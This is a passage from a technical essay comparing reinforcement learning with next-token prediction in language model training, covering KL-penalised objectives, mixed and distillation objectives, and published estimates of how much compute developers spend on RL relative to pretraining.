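Here $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects for stale rollouts, and $M_{i,t}$ can exclude individual tokens from the loss. If $\rho$, $M$ and $A$ all equal 1 and the text comes from a corpus, the formula is the cross-entropy loss.

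*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, concludes from this likeness that RL is a way of manufacturing data. A developer spends compute finding attempts that pass a check, then trains the model to predict them. This is a fair description of the simplest methods, but it leaves out much of what makes RL different.

### What the likeness hides

The most important difference is who supplies the text. In the toy task from Tsilivis and colleagues, where a model must multiply 50 values of +1 or −1, a change in the mixture of texts decides between failure and success even though the loss stays the same. A worked solution always starts by repeating the first value, because that is the first partial product. A bare answer is a guess, and it equals the first value half the time. If a share $s$ of the texts are worked solutions, then after the first value the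 odds of continuing against stopping are $s$ to $(1-s)/2$. A model that always picks the more probable token therefore writes out the steps only if

$$s > \frac{1-s}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s > \frac{1}{3}$$

The experiments showed the same threshold. When a quarter of the texts included worked solutions, the model's most probable answer was still no better than chance after 12.8 million strings. Keeping only the model's correct answers raises the share with worked solutions to 40%, above the threshold, and next-token training on those answers then succeeds. A person could have achieved the same by adding worked solutions to the original corpus. The advantage of RL here is that it selects the texts automatically and only needs a check of the answer.

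Another difference is that RL can use negative weights, which have no counterpart in ordinary prediction. The push on a token's raw score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It therefore fades as training raises $p$ toward 1, but grows as training lowers $p$. With negative weights on a fixed dataset, the loss could fall without limit, since $\log p$ has no lower bound. This is one reason trainers need fresh rollouts and clipping. A negative weight also doesn't show what the model should have written instead. Even so, negative weights seem to be useful. Tsilivis and colleagues found that a method that keeps only correct answers became unstable when the model sampled very freely and the reward covered just the final answer. They attribute this to the lack of negative rewards combined with the sparse reward.

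Pretraining and RL also assign credit differently over long outputs. A pretraining corpus provides a separate target for every token. In Xiaomi's RL training, each step uses 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and the roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens in a rollout initially share one advantage. To get more information from each rollout, Xiaomi has other models compare the solutions within a group, so two programs that pass the same tests can receive different credit. For the larger model, this grading took 12.7% of the cost of RL, and generating the rollouts took 43.8%. More than half of the cost therefore went to producing and judging text, whereas a pretraining corpus provides text ready-made.

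### Cross-entropy as a kind of reward

The likeness also works in the other direction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, treat the choice of a single token as a complete RL episode and ask what reward would reproduce the next-token gradient. Let $x$ be the true token and $a$ any token the model might choose. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \sum_a p_\theta(a)\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(a=x)}{p_\theta(a)}\right]\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a)$$

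where $\mathbb{1}(a=x)$ is 1 if the model chose the true token and 0 otherwise. The expression in square brackets plays the part of the reward. It is $1/p$ for the true token and zero for every other token.

If the model gives "France" a probability of 0.25, the reward for choosing it is 4, and the model receives it a quarter of the time. If the probability is 0.001, the reward is 1,000, received on average once in a thousand attempts. The average reward is therefore always exactly 1, however good or bad the model is, whereas a reward usually represents a fixed goal that a better model achieves more often. The formula works only because training treats the reward as a constant at each step, although it changes whenever the model does.

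The factor $1/p$ matters in practice. An ordinary reward of 1 for a correct guess gives the gradient $p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, which at a probability of 0.001 is a thousand times weaker than the cross-entropy gradient. A model learning from samples would also have to guess about a thousand times before it received the reward once. Cross-entropy needs no guesses because it uses the true token from the text. The recasting is also limited because every episode lasts one token and starts from a context in the corpus, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes as it would in a rollout.

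Wu and colleagues use the formula to try out other rewards in pretraining. They change the reward for the true token to

$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta'}}$$

where $\beta' = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. (They write $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) For a token with probability 0.25, the reward is 4 under cross-entropy, 4.44 with $\beta' = -0.25$ and 3.32 with $\beta' = 0.5$. A negative value makes the model concentrate its probability on fewer tokens, and a positive value leaves it more spread out. In other runs they gave small rewards or penalties to wrong tokens, depending on whether they were among the model's 100 most probable.

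They pretrained models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Perplexity ended at similar low values under the different rewards. But after a further 100 billion tokens of mid-training, the models with $\beta' = -0.25$ did better than the cross-entropy models on both knowledge and reasoning. They also did better in the subsequent RL on mathematics, contrary to the common expectation that a more varied model explores better. Their lead after RL could come partly from having started it ahead.

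This is a problem for Pachocki's use of perplexity, because if models with similar loss respond differently to the same RL, the loss does not fully describe what pretraining has prepared a model to learn. The experiments are far smaller than commercial training runs, and Wu and colleagues varied the reward only within a narrow range. But the experiments show that a developer can change the pretraining loss and still keep the prediction task and measure perplexity.

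### What a KL penalty does to the predictor

Whether a finished model still counts as a predictor depends largely on the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out which model would score best on reward minus penalty. Let $\pi_0$ be the pretrained model and $x$ a complete text. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left[r(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

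Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The product in the denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

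$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, the pretrained predictor with each text's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the pretrained model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The multiplier for a correct answer is $e^5$, or about 148, so its new probability is

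$$\frac{0.01 \times 148.4}{0.01 \times 148.4 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.60$$

The objective peaks at 60% accuracy because the penalty grows faster than the reward beyond that point. An unchanged model scores 0.01, the model at 60% scores 0.18, and a model that was always right would score 0.08, since the penalty would subtract 0.92 from its reward. The optimal model also keeps the relative frequencies of correct answers, so if the pretrained model wrote one correct solution twice as often as another, the optimal model does too.

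Multiplying an answer's probability by 148 has no effect if that probability is zero. Language models give every token a probability above zero, but some sampling methods can reduce it to zero. Xiaomi uses top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens up to a set total probability, so no other token can appear at that point in the rollout.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a judge would approve text $x$ with probability $a(x)$, and the reward is $\log a(x)$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model's distribution is exactly the pretrained model's distribution conditioned on the judge's approval. With $\beta = 0.2$, the pretrained probabilities are weighted by $a(x)^5$ instead of $a(x)$, as if five independent judges had all approved. On this reading, RL conditions the predictor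 on additional evidence rather than replacing it.

### Training with a weak penalty or none

The result is different with the settings that developers of reasoning models use. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a $\beta$ of 0.001, which makes the multiplier $e^{1000}$, or about 10⁴³⁴. With a penalty that weak, the optimal model is right practically every time, even if the pretrained model found the answer once in a billion attempts. Training may not reach that optimum, though, because R1-Zero made only about 5.3 million attempts in total. It would almost certainly never produce such an answer unless learning from easier problems first made it more likely.

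DeepSeek regularly replaces the reference model, which further weakens the tie to the original predictor. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, suppose training reaches the 60% optimum, then continues with the resulting model as the new reference. The odds of a correct answer grow by another factor of 148, and its probability rises to 99.6%. R1-Zero's training was long enough for about 25 such replacements.

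Without the penalty, there is no longer a unique optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that the reward alone is highest when the model writes only the best-scoring text, or any mixture of the texts tied for best. They call this distribution collapse. It can happen even with a perfect reward, which gives the model no reason to keep any variety. They cite loss of fluency and variety in tasks from translation to writing code, and conclude that RL with a KL penalty succeeds more because the penalty ties the model to the predictor than because the training maximizes reward.

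Later results have weakened that conclusion. Xiaomi's loss contains no KL term, yet its larger model rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, during RL. One explanation is that collapse is where training would end if it went on forever, and developers stop long before then. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that stopping once the model has moved a certain distance acts as an implicit KL penalty, and that an explicit one often adds little. It also notes that the Bayesian result no longer strictly applies to such training. Another explanation is that the rewards are pass-or-fail. A group in which every rollout succeeds produces no update, so once the model is reliably right, training does not push it toward one correct solution over another.

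It is therefore reasonable to call the finished model a predictor after light RL, but harder to justify after heavy RL. A pretrained model's probabilities estimate how often people write something. After long RL training with little or no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the probability of a solution mostly reflects how well similar solutions scored. The same model can behave in both ways. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, predicted text far better when it answered immediately than when it reasoned first.

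### Mixed objectives

Much of current training falls between the two pure cases.

| Training | Where the text comes from | What each token's update depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people | The true next token |
| Multi-token prediction | Mostly people | The next token and one or more after it |
| Fine-tuning on filtered rollouts | A model, after a checker has selected | The next token of the selected text |
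| RL | The model in training | The score of the whole rollout |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | A teacher model's probabilities |

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT from 2022, combined two of these in a single update. Its RL stage had a KL penalty, and one version also added the next-token gradient on pretraining text:

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = J_{\text{KL}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{corpus}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

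The KL penalty compares the models only on the new model's responses to RL prompts, while the added term keeps the new model good at predicting ordinary text, including text that no RL prompt would elicit. Reinforcement mid-training is a more recent, related method that applies the next-token loss to the tokens that RL leaves out.

Multi-token prediction changes the pretraining loss itself, but only slightly. Additional output modules predict tokens further ahead, and the training loss becomes

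$$L = L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \text{CE}_k$$

where $\text{CE}_k$ is the cross-entropy for the $k$-th module and $\alpha_k$ its weight. According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), this gives the model more to learn from each text, and the modules can later draft tokens to speed up writing. The MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next models have adopted DeepSeek's version. Strictly speaking, these developers no longer train on next-token prediction alone, but every term is still a cross-entropy on existing text.

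On-policy distillation is harder to classify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or programming, with fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then merges the specialists into a single model, the student. The student writes its own text, and training minimizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(o) - \log \pi_T(o)\right]$$

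where $\pi_T$ is the specialist that acts as teacher. This is the divergence from Korbak and colleagues' derivation with the teacher in place of $\pi^*$. It is therefore equivalent to RL with a KL penalty in which the reward is $\beta \log(\pi_T/\pi_0)$, which is high for text that the teacher finds more probable than the reference model does. Unlike an ordinary reward, it gives a separate signal for each token.

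Next-token training also minimizes a KL divergence, as Korbak and colleagues note, but with the two distributions swapped. Its loss averages over text from the corpus, so it heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to anything people actually wrote. On-policy distillation penalizes the student only for what it writes itself, so the student can neglect some of the teacher's rarer solutions with little penalty. A person counting how much compute goes to "prediction" could defensibly include this stage or leave it out.

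### When reinforcement learning writes the pretraining text

The labels become less informative still when a model's successful rollouts go into the training text of its successor. If a checker passes only correct rollouts, the resulting text follows the distribution

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,b(x)$$

with $b(x)$ equal to 1 for a correct text and 0 for an incorrect one. Korbak and colleagues use this form for hard constraints such as a ban on curse words. It is also where the KL optimum ends up for a pass-or-fail reward as $\beta$ approaches zero, because the multiplier for correct answers grows without limit while their relative proportions stay the same. Ordinary next-token training on these texts therefore aims at the same distribution as RL with a vanishing penalty. The loss is cross-entropy, but a reward has decided what there is to predict.

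Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI feeds data from its training programmes back into mid-training. Xiaomi has publicly described a partly similar practice. Its mid-training mixture includes records of agents working on programming, research and other tasks, to give the model more promising things to try during RL, but Xiaomi does not explain how it obtained the records.

Even a modest share of such text could make a large difference to later RL. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success. If mid-training on an earlier model's solutions raises the rate to 30%, 99.7% of groups contain a success, and most of them provide a learning signal.

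When a new base model can already solve a kind of problem, it may have learned to do so by compressing solutions that RL discovered in an earlier model. Pachocki would credit the compressor for the ability, and RL would appear only to elicit it. Testing what next-token prediction achieves alone requires a corpus without such material, so Wu and colleagues kept synthetic long reasoning out of every stage of their training. Few commercial base models now allow such a clean test.

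### Whether an early design choice has become entrenched

Developers have dropped many of their other early choices, which is evidence against inertia as the reason next-token prediction has survived. The inertia explanation is that developers adopted next-token prediction early, built everything else around it, and now find it too costly to replace.

DeepSeek kept the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, and left multi-token prediction unchanged from its previous generation of models. But it replaced the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, with one that compresses the earlier text. With a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek also redesigned the connections between layers and adopted a new optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

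Xiaomi pretrained with AdamW, the usual optimizer, but switched to a variant of the newer Muon during mid-training after finding that AdamW made less and less efficient use of the large batches Xiaomi wanted for RL. Earlier work had warned that such a switch could damage a model, but Xiaomi saw no jump in the loss. Xiaomi thus changed how it ran an earlier stage to suit RL, while keeping that stage's loss function the same.

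Developers now also use cross-entropy on new kinds of data, which habit alone does not explain well. Xiaomi trained its image encoder from scratch by attaching it to a small language model and using only a cross-entropy loss. Developers often train image encoders with contrastive objectives, which teach a model to match images with their captions, but Xiaomi did not use them. Xiaomi also turns sound into discrete tokens. Developers seem to value cross-entropy because it provides a target at every position and works for any data they can cut into tokens.

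The output format is arguably more entrenched than the loss, and RL has made it more so. Computing the policy gradient requires the log probability of each rollout. For a model that writes one token at a time, this is exactly the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. For a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions at once and can reach the same text in many different orders, it can generally only be approximated. Every RL algorithm, grader and software tool that developers build for token-by-token models therefore makes that format harder to leave.

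The fairest test of whether developers keep cross-entropy as the pretraining loss out of habit would be an alternative that beats it at equal compute and that they still don't use. RLP does not qualify yet, because applying it to every token would take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary pretraining. The reshaped reward from Wu and colleagues is a better candidate, since it needs little beyond a different weight on each token's gradient. They have tested it only in models of up to 20 billion parameters, of which one billion are active for any token. If other groups confirm the gain in much larger models and developers still keep plain cross-entropy, habit will be a more convincing explanation than it is now.

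## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

The openly documented models of 2025 used far more compute for pretraining than for RL. But xAI and Cursor have claimed that they used at least as much compute for later training as for pretraining, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the split for their leading models. RL's share can also differ severalfold depending on whether one counts operations, chip time or money.

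### The published figures

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case, and it shows that outside estimates can be far off. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, based on an earlier estimate that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens at a cost of about $1 million. That is about 20% of Epoch AI's figure for pretraining DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), or 18% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP calculated with the $6ND$ rule.

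DeepSeek later published the chip time it used in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, training R1 took 41,000, and making the fine-tuning data took 5,000, for a total of 147,000. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip, NVIDIA's H800. The RL programme therefore used 5.5% as much chip time as pretraining.

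R1-Zero's settings also show that 2 trillion tokens is too many. It made about 5.3 million attempts, with a limit of 32,768 tokens each until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. If every attempt had run to the limit, the total would have been 211 billion tokens, about a tenth of the estimate. R1's own training used less than half as much chip time as R1-Zero and could not have made up the difference. At $10N$ operations per token, which includes a pass through the reference model for the KL penalty, R1-Zero's RL comes to at most 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.4% of pretraining. (This leaves out the extra work of relating tokens to one another in long texts.)

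OpenAI has given only a relative figure. Its chart shows ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, whose full version came out four months earlier. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis covers. Epoch AI infers that it covers only RL, because the first point for o1 has 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores about 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely for a model with so little total training. Even if Epoch AI is right, RL's share of training compute can't be calculated from the chart, because the amount used for o1 is unknown.

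Two smaller projects used very little RL. NVIDIA reports 140,000 GPU-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Meta used to pretrain the original base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI multiplied 90 steps by 64 problems, 8 attempts and about 10,000 tokens per attempt to get 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.01% of pretraining. Before RL, Llama-Nemotron Ultra had learned from reasoning written by R1, and Phi-4-reasoning from reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, both of which had been through RL themselves.

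The Chinese company MiniMax reported that RL for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs (roughly 258,000 GPU-hours) and cost about $535,000. Just before RL, MiniMax had trained the base model, which has 45.9 billion active parameters, on a further 7.5 trillion tokens, using 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the GPUs ran at 5% to 20% of their peak speed during RL, then RL used 2% to 9% as much compute as this last part of pretraining, and a smaller percentage of the compute used for pretraining as a whole.

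Later claims are higher but less precise. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. In February 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said it had scaled up RL 20-fold for its model Composer 1.5, and that post-training had used more compute than the pretraining of the base model. The DeepSeek and Cursor claims cover all of post-training, so RL's share could be somewhat smaller.

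Each RL step for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 uses 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task. At 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per rollout, that is about 2.8 to 3.8 billion tokens. RL takes $8N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters, while pretraining takes $6N$ for each of its 30 trillion tokens. One RL step therefore uses between 0.012% and 0.017% as much compute as pretraining, regardless of $N$. Xiaomi would need about 6,000 to 8,000 such steps to match pretraining, or somewhat fewer if we include the extra compute needed to process such long texts.

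| Model | RL compute | Pretraining compute | RL as a percentage of pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 18% to 20% | Outside estimate, almost certainly too high |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero and data generation | 147,000 GPU-hours | 2.66 million GPU-hours | 5.5% of chip time | Developer statement |
| o1 to o3 | Tenfold increase | Not disclosed | Unknown | Developer chart; that it shows RL compute is an inference |
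| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Less than 1% | Outside estimate from the developer's GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Over 10,000 times as much | Less than 0.01% | Outside estimate from the developer's settings |
| MiniMax-M1 | About 258,000 GPU-hours | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the last 7.5 trillion tokens | 2% to 9% of that part | Inference from developer statements |
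| Grok 4 | No absolute figure | No absolute figure | About 100% | Developer chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No absolute figure | No absolute figure | More than 10% of cost, for all post-training | Developer statement |
| Composer 1.5 | No absolute figure | No absolute figure | More than 100%, for all post-training | Developer statement |
| MiMo-V2.6 (larger model) | 2.8 to 3.8 billion tokens per step | 30 trillion tokens | About 12% to 17% per 1,000 steps | Inference from developer's settings |

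The percentages express RL compute as a share of pretraining compute, not of the total. At 20%, RL accounts for a sixth of the two stages' combined compute, and at 100% it accounts for half.

### Operations, chip time and money

A chip that waits for data costs as much per hour as one that calculates. The fraction of its top speed that a training run achieves is called utilisation, and RL usually has a lower one than pretraining. If RL accounts for a share $f$ of the operations in the two stages, its share of the chip time is

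$$t = \frac{f/u_{\text{RL}}}{f/u_{\text{RL}} + (1-f)/u_{\text{pre}}}$$

where $u_{\text{RL}}$ and $u_{\text{pre}}$ are the two utilisations. Suppose RL takes 25% of the operations, at 10% utilisation, and pretraining takes the rest at 30%. The two terms are then 0.25/0.1 and 0.75/0.3, which are both 2.5, so RL takes 50% of the chip time. Two people could report these numbers for the same model and both be right.

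The main reason for the low utilisation is the way a model writes text. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX and previously worked on Google's AI chips, explains it in a lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. To add one token to each of $B$ texts, the chips must do the arithmetic and must also read the weights and the stored record of each text from memory. The slower of the two sets a minimum time for the step:

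$$t_{\text{step}} \ge \max\left(\frac{2BN_{\text{active}}}{F},\ \frac{M + B\,n\,k}{W}\right)$$

$N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of parameters used for each token, $F$ the number of operations the chips can do per second, $M$ the size of all the weights in bytes, $n$ the length of each text so far, $k$ the number of bytes stored per token, and $W$ the number of bytes the chips can read per second.

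The chips read the weights once per step however many texts they are working on, so a larger $B$ means less reading per text. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Suppose each parameter is stored in one byte and the chips can do 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If we ignore the record of earlier tokens, arithmetic and reading take equally long when $B$ is about 2,700. With only 270 texts per copy of the model, the chips would spend a tenth of the time calculating. Pope says that serving users without such batching can raise the cost a thousandfold.

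Large batches are hard to sustain in RL. Generating each token requires reading a stored record of the rollout so far, which grows with the rollout's length. Each rollout has its own record, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount of data read per rollout. Rollouts also finish at different times, and near the end a few long ones may still be running while most of the hardware sits idle. Pretraining has neither problem because its text already exists.

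DeepSeek's figures agree with this. V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a utilisation of about 35% of what 2.66 million chip-hours could have provided at full 16-bit speed. R1-Zero's utilisation was at most 22%, since its training took no more than 7.8 × 10²² operations and its 101,000 chip-hours could have provided 3.6 × 10²³. The true figure must be lower unless every rollout ran to its maximum length.

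The size of the correction is uncertain. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For RL, they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. If utilisation is at the geometric mean of each range, an RL share of 25% of operations becomes 43% of chip time with the main-text range and 71% with the appendix range. An analyst who knows only the number of operations therefore cannot tell whether such a developer uses more chip time for RL or for pretraining.

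Money adds the price of a chip-hour, which Denain and Wu put at $1.50 to $3.00:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{top speed per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

If a developer pays the same price for chip time in both stages, each stage's share of spending equals its share of chip time. The two shares can differ if the developer generates rollouts on older or cheaper chips, which can be suitable because generating text depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

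Chip time or money better measures how much developers invest in RL, because those are the resources they spend. Counting operations gives a better estimate of how much computation shapes the model's weights, although roughly a quarter of RL's operations only generate text.

### Whose pretraining, and which experiments

Post-training's share of the compute behind Composer 1.5 depends on whether the total includes the base model's pretraining. If another company pretrained the base model, close to 100% of Cursor's own training compute went to post-training. Suppose the base model took 100 units of compute and Cursor's post-training took 110. Post-training would then be 52% of the combined total. Both figures are accurate, but only the second is relevant to how much next-token prediction contributed to the finished model.

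By contrast, the RL compute for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra is negligible next to the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP Meta used to pretrain its base model, though it could be a large share of the compute NVIDIA itself used. Counting only NVIDIA's RL also leaves out the RL used to train R1, whose reasoning the model learned to imitate. Epoch AI notes that this makes it hard to infer the amount of RL from a reasoning model's performance.

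The figure for RL also depends on how pretraining compute is divided among models that share a base. DeepSeek built both V3 and R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base. Counting all of the pretraining compute toward R1 gives the 5.5% in the table, but splitting it evenly between the two models doubles the figure to 11%. If OpenAI used the same base for o1, o3 and later models, as SemiAnalysis claims, one pretraining run supported several rounds of RL, and the company's total RL compute could have caught up with pretraining before any single model's did.

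Counting experiments changes the total even for R1, which includes the R1-Zero experiment. If R1-Zero is excluded as research, R1's own training took 41,000 chip-hours, or 1.5% of the pretraining figure. Including it is more reasonable because R1 needed what it produced, but a company with hundreds of trial runs could choose to count almost any number of them.

Denain and Wu measured how much of a company's research spending goes to final runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of the models it releases. They took OpenAI's spending from Epoch AI's earlier estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, they used the companies' stock market listing documents. They then estimated the cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later.

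| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 and first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

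M1's RL run cost about $535,000, or 0.4% of MiniMax's research spending over the year. That percentage is low partly because it excludes the RL experiments that preceded the run, and nobody outside the company knows what those cost. The uncertainty is greater for OpenAI. If RL had made up 20% of spending on its final runs in 2024, that would have been 1.9% of research spending. In principle, RL experiments could have accounted for all or none of the 90.4% spent on work other than final runs, so RL's total share could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, but spending on final runs isn't enough to narrow the range.

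The compute used to generate training data is also hard to classify. Generating solutions for a successor model's mid-training uses compute in the same way as generating rollouts for RL. If a company counts the compute for those solutions as data generation, RL's share looks smaller, and the next-token training on them makes pretraining's share look larger.

### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

In the same article as its estimate for R1, Epoch AI wrote that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with the total training compute of the largest models "perhaps within a year". After that, RL compute could grow no faster than total training compute, which was growing only about fourfold a year.

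The arithmetic behind a forecast like this is simple. If RL compute starts at $C_{\text{RL}}$ and the frontier at $C_{\text{max}}$, and they multiply by $g_{\text{RL}}$ and $g_{\text{max}}$ each year, they meet after

$$T = \frac{\ln(C_{\text{max}}/C_{\text{RL}})}{\ln(g_{\text{RL}}/g_{\text{max}})}$$

years. Start from 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL and 10²⁶ for the frontier, with RL growing tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year. $T$ is then ln 167/ln 250, or 0.93 years. Growing tenfold every three months would shorten this to eight months, and every five months would lengthen it to 15.

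The forecast started from an estimate for R1 that was too high. If DeepSeek's 147,000 hours ran at 10% utilisation, they amount to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and the meeting point moves from 11 months away to 16. Correcting an error of more than a factor of ten adds only about five months because the assumed growth is so fast. The forecast depends much more on whether that growth continued.

The only direct support comes from Grok 4. If its chart is accurate, xAI's reinforcement learning compute matched its pretraining compute two months after Epoch AI's article, sooner than in even the fastest of these calculations. But the chart came from a product launch and had no absolute figures, so nobody can check whether it counted operations or chip time.

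DeepSeek's figures suggest that RL compute has grown much more slowly than 1,000-fold a year. RL for R1 took 5.5% as much chip time as pretraining in January 2025, and post-training for V3.2 took more than 10% as much that December. "More than 10%" is only a minimum, but DeepSeek wanted to show how far it had scaled up post-training, so it would presumably have mentioned 50% if it had reached it. Growth of 1,000-fold a year would have taken RL far past pretraining in those 11 months.

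Composer 1.5's developer used more compute for post-training than went into pretraining its base model. This does not confirm Epoch AI's forecast that RL would reach the overall frontier of training compute, because the base model may have been much smaller than the largest models, and a smaller base model's pretraining compute is easier to exceed.

Epoch AI's forecast was conditional. It warned that growth could stall if developers ran out of suitable problems, if RL did not carry over well beyond mathematics and programming, or if experiments kept requiring extra resources. Later evidence suggests that at least one large developer scaled RL about as fast as Epoch AI thought possible, while DeepSeek, with less hardware, scaled it much more slowly. There is too little evidence to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has reached the meeting point, or when.

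Epoch AI also thought that progress might slow once RL could no longer grow faster than total compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* similarly estimates that the rapid scaling of RL can continue for "probably not much more than another year". Progress at Anthropic has instead sped up, for reasons that may have little to do with the amount of compute. Epoch AI had allowed for this possibility, since better data and algorithms might have driven much of the earlier progress.

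### An argument for equal spending

Because developers disclose so little, another approach is to estimate how a sensible developer would divide its compute. Pope argues for a roughly equal split between pretraining, RL and serving (running the finished model for users).

If a model's quality depends on the product of what the developer spends on pretraining and on RL, the cheapest way to reach any given quality is to spend equally on both, because an extra dollar helps most where the developer has spent least. For example, if the model needs a product of 16, spending 4 on each costs 8 in total, while spending 2 on one and 8 on the other costs 10.

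Serving enters through the size of the model. A smaller model is cheaper to run but needs more training to reach the same quality. If training it to that quality costs $A/N^k$ and serving it costs $SN$, then the total

$$\frac{A}{N^k} + SN$$

is lowest when serving costs $k$ times as much as training. For an equal three-way split, serving must cost half as much as pretraining and RL together, so $k$ has to be ½. Halving the size of the model would then raise the cost of training it by 41%.

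The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If doubling the pretraining budget did as much for quality as quadrupling the RL budget, pretraining should get twice as much money as RL. The result also requires that the developer can predict how many tokens users will buy, has enough good text and enough tasks to spend the money on, and can choose the model's size. A company that applies RL to an existing base model has already paid for pretraining, so it should spend on RL for as long as that brings the better return. The argument also assumes a relationship between RL spending and quality that has to be measured experimentally.

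Spending the same amount on pretraining, RL and serving can buy different numbers of tokens, because the chip time per token differs. Suppose pretraining runs at 30% utilisation and both RL and serving run at 10%. Each pretraining token then takes $6N/0.3 = 20N$ in chip time, each RL token $8N/0.1 = 80N$ and each served token $2N/0.1 = 20N$. For a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek-V3-Base, an equal split of spending would mean 3.7 trillion RL tokens and 14.8 trillion tokens served to users. R1-Zero generated at most 0.21 trillion tokens in RL, so by this standard DeepSeek's RL was still at an early stage.

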